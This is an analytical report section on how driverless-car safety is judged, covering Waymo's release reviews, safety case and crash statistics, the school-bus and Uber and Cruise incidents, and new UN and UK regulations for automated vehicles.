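The plan depends on the quality of its tests. A protocol that checked only the overall detection rate would allow an update that had become worse for a small group of patients, and one that reused the same scans for every update would gradually become a weaker test. Reviewers can ask about both problems before the first update, but the manufacturer still has to monitor each version in use because it may fail in a way nobody has imagined.

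## How have driverless-car developers combined process, measurement and frequent releases?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, tests each new software version before release, much as an FDA change control plan requires, but it sets the tests and judges the results itself. By June 2026 its driverless taxis were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so the company's predictions can now be checked against a long record on public roads.

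### An argument about the release procedure

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case but doesn't include the case itself. The case's top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards, so the claim includes a social judgement that can't be made by testing.

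Waymo divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as a malicious person getting into the car.

Before each release, Waymo reviews whether the particular combination of software, vehicle and service area is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria used in this review. Several concern the car's predicted performance, including its collision rate compared with human drivers and how well it obeys traffic rules. Others concern the development work, such as whether engineers have finished the planned safety analyses and are resolving serious problems on time. The specialists responsible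 for each method report to a committee, which drafts a recommendation for a Safety Board.

The board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula, because nobody can yet add up risks from so many different sources. No criterion automatically outranks the others. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage or starting with a few cars. If a faulty version caused one injury crash per 100,000 miles, it would cause about 40 in a week across the whole fleet. In a first phase of 50,000 miles, it would probably cause none. The small first phase therefore limits the harm, but the injury count alone would probably not expose the fault.

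The safety case is one level above these reviews and is meant to show that using the procedure consistently will keep each new release acceptably safe. It is therefore largely a process argument, but the process includes measuring every release. Waymo can keep the same argument through frequent updates and replace only the measurement results.

Waymo checks the argument with what it calls a case credibility assessment. It starts from the top claim to judge whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria are sufficient together. It also starts from the evidence to judge how rigorous each method is, how consistently staff follow it, and how much of the problem it covers. For example, one method simulates traffic conflicts and compares the car with a model of a sober, attentive driver. This method covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so other methods have to cover those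 that the Waymo car starts.

The company records its arguments in tables instead of diagrams. Each row contains an argument, its evidence, their limitations, and a counter-argument or alternative with the reason for rejecting it. This makes the search for defeaters a routine part of writing the case, though an author could still enter weak objections. The people who write the case are independent of those who developed the methods, but the reviewers are internal. The 2025 paper also leaves out the numerical targets, so readers can't tell how bad a result must be to stop a release.

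### What 271 million miles show

Outsiders can check the outcome more easily than the procedure, because American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The totals for any-injury, airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

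| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| – between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| – front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| – with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
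| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Injuries from ghost braking would mostly fall in that category, and even there the rate is about half the rate for human drivers.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage records for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

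Chance matters most for the smallest counts. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is 79% to 85%. These intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, such as those from differences in weather or time of day that the mileage records can't capture.

Waymo produces these figures itself, but others can reproduce them from the public data. The method also passed peer review in 2025, in a study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. An independent study by IIHS found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). Carscoops'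 *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, and its results point in the same direction.

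Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than average drivers would have on the same kinds of streets.

### Deaths, new cities and new software

The record doesn't yet support a similar claim about deaths, which is why Waymo does not report them separately. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or three or four in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, that would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. A single fatal crash would make the result inconclusive, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco caused one that involved an empty Waymo car. The national rate also includes freeways, so a fair comparison would need a local benchmark.

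Waymo offers simulation as indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a reduction in deaths plausible, but they can't show whether the cars cause kinds of fatal crash that human drivers don't.

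New cities raise a similar problem. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo's cars had been in no crashes with serious injuries, compared with about 1.2 expected from human drivers. Average drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance. Injury and airbag crashes are common enough to show a significant reduction in Atlanta, but for serious injuries Waymo has to assume that its results elsewhere apply there too.

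Waymo makes a similar assumption about software by pooling data from every version since the service began. It points out that splitting the data into smaller groups would give less certain results, and that researchers routinely pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but judging the current version from the result also requires assuming that no update has made the cars much worse.

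Crash counts would give Waymo only a limited check on that assumption. Suppose it uses a version for four weeks, during which the fleet drives 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 3.4 serious crashes over that distance, so even a month with none would barely show that the version is safer than human drivers. Injury crashes are more informative because they are more frequent. At Waymo's average rate there would be about 11, and a version that doubled the rate would cause about 21, which a monthly count would probably reveal. By then, however, about ten more injury crashes would have happened than with the old version.

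### The stopped school buses

Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then passed it anyway. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December.

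Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) notes that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

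Crash statistics could not have exposed this fault, because Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. An audit that only checked for the right procedures could also have missed it, because Waymo's release criteria already included obeying traffic rules, with target rates for the most important ones. A more demanding auditor could have asked how many stopped buses the cars had met in testing and how often they had passed one illegally. Field evidence from outside the company prompted the investigation.

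The agency's finding shows that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but not that it had no effect. Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, and more than a third of its total mileage to June 2026 came in the first half of that year. People were probably also looking for violations more carefully. Judging the update requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

An earlier recall went better. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it at an unusual angle. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go, and the second car crashed because this systematic fault was present in every car. Neither crash injured anyone. Waymo identified the cause from the two crashes and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. Field monitoring worked here because the first failures were visible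 and minor.

### Uber and the missing safety plan

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 is the clearest case for auditing the process. Uber's software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but the NTSB also found serious failings in how the company ran its tests. Its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone shortly before the crash. Uber could have checked recordings to see whether its operators were watching the road, but it rarely did.

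The engineers had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever their own system was driving. To avoid braking for hazards that weren't there, they made their system wait one second after detecting an emergency before it acted. Both decisions made the car depend more on an operator whom nobody was supervising effectively.

A competent auditor could have found most of this before the crash by asking who would brake if the software did not. Test mileage would have helped little. Uber had announced 2 million test miles by the end of 2017, but even with no deaths over that distance, the zero-failure formula would have ruled out only rates above one death in about 670,000 miles, which is more than 100 times the human rate. The NTSB mainly blamed the operator's inattention, but it traced the contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture and recommended that Uber adopt a safety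 management system, meaning formal responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks.

### Cruise and the unreported dragging

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

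Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of seeing even one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the cars could easily have driven that far without one. A hazard analysis had a better chance of finding the problem, because the team could have asked what the car should do after a collision if it couldn't locate the other person. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions but disastrous when somebody is under the car. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would keep the car still after a crash like this one.

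The car's recordings showed almost at once what had happened, but Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Field monitoring had produced the right evidence, but the regulator could not rely on the company to report it.

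### How regulators combine the evidence

Each of these failures needed a different kind of check, and regulators have begun to require several at once. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have a safety management system and submit a safety case showing that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It must also show that its tests, including any simulations, are credible, and monitor the vehicles in service. The draft rules made the management system subject to audit and required companies to report serious occurrences.

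A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. This approach makes sense for systems that differ widely and change often, since developers would soon train their systems for any fixed set of test scenarios. But it gives great influence to the people who assess the safety case. They could differ in how much risk they accept, and they might favor a manufacturer with a persuasive argument over one with a safer car.

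The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which serve countries with different approval systems. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the expected date of entry into force, but countries still have to implement them. Canada, for example, is expected to update its vehicle standards in the coming years (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did over the school buses. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

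Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and makes a named company responsible for how it behaves afterwards. The Act lets inspectors investigate incidents, and it addresses the problem that Cruise exposed by making it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify safety information. In 2025 the government planned to permit small passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

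The Act is unusual in setting a standard for how safe the vehicles must be. Its safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than Waymo's crash benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it is harder to measure. Police reports may show that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo's simulated driver, which is modelled as always sober and watching the road, is one possible substitute, but an assessor would have to decide whether it reacts as quickly as a careful person would.
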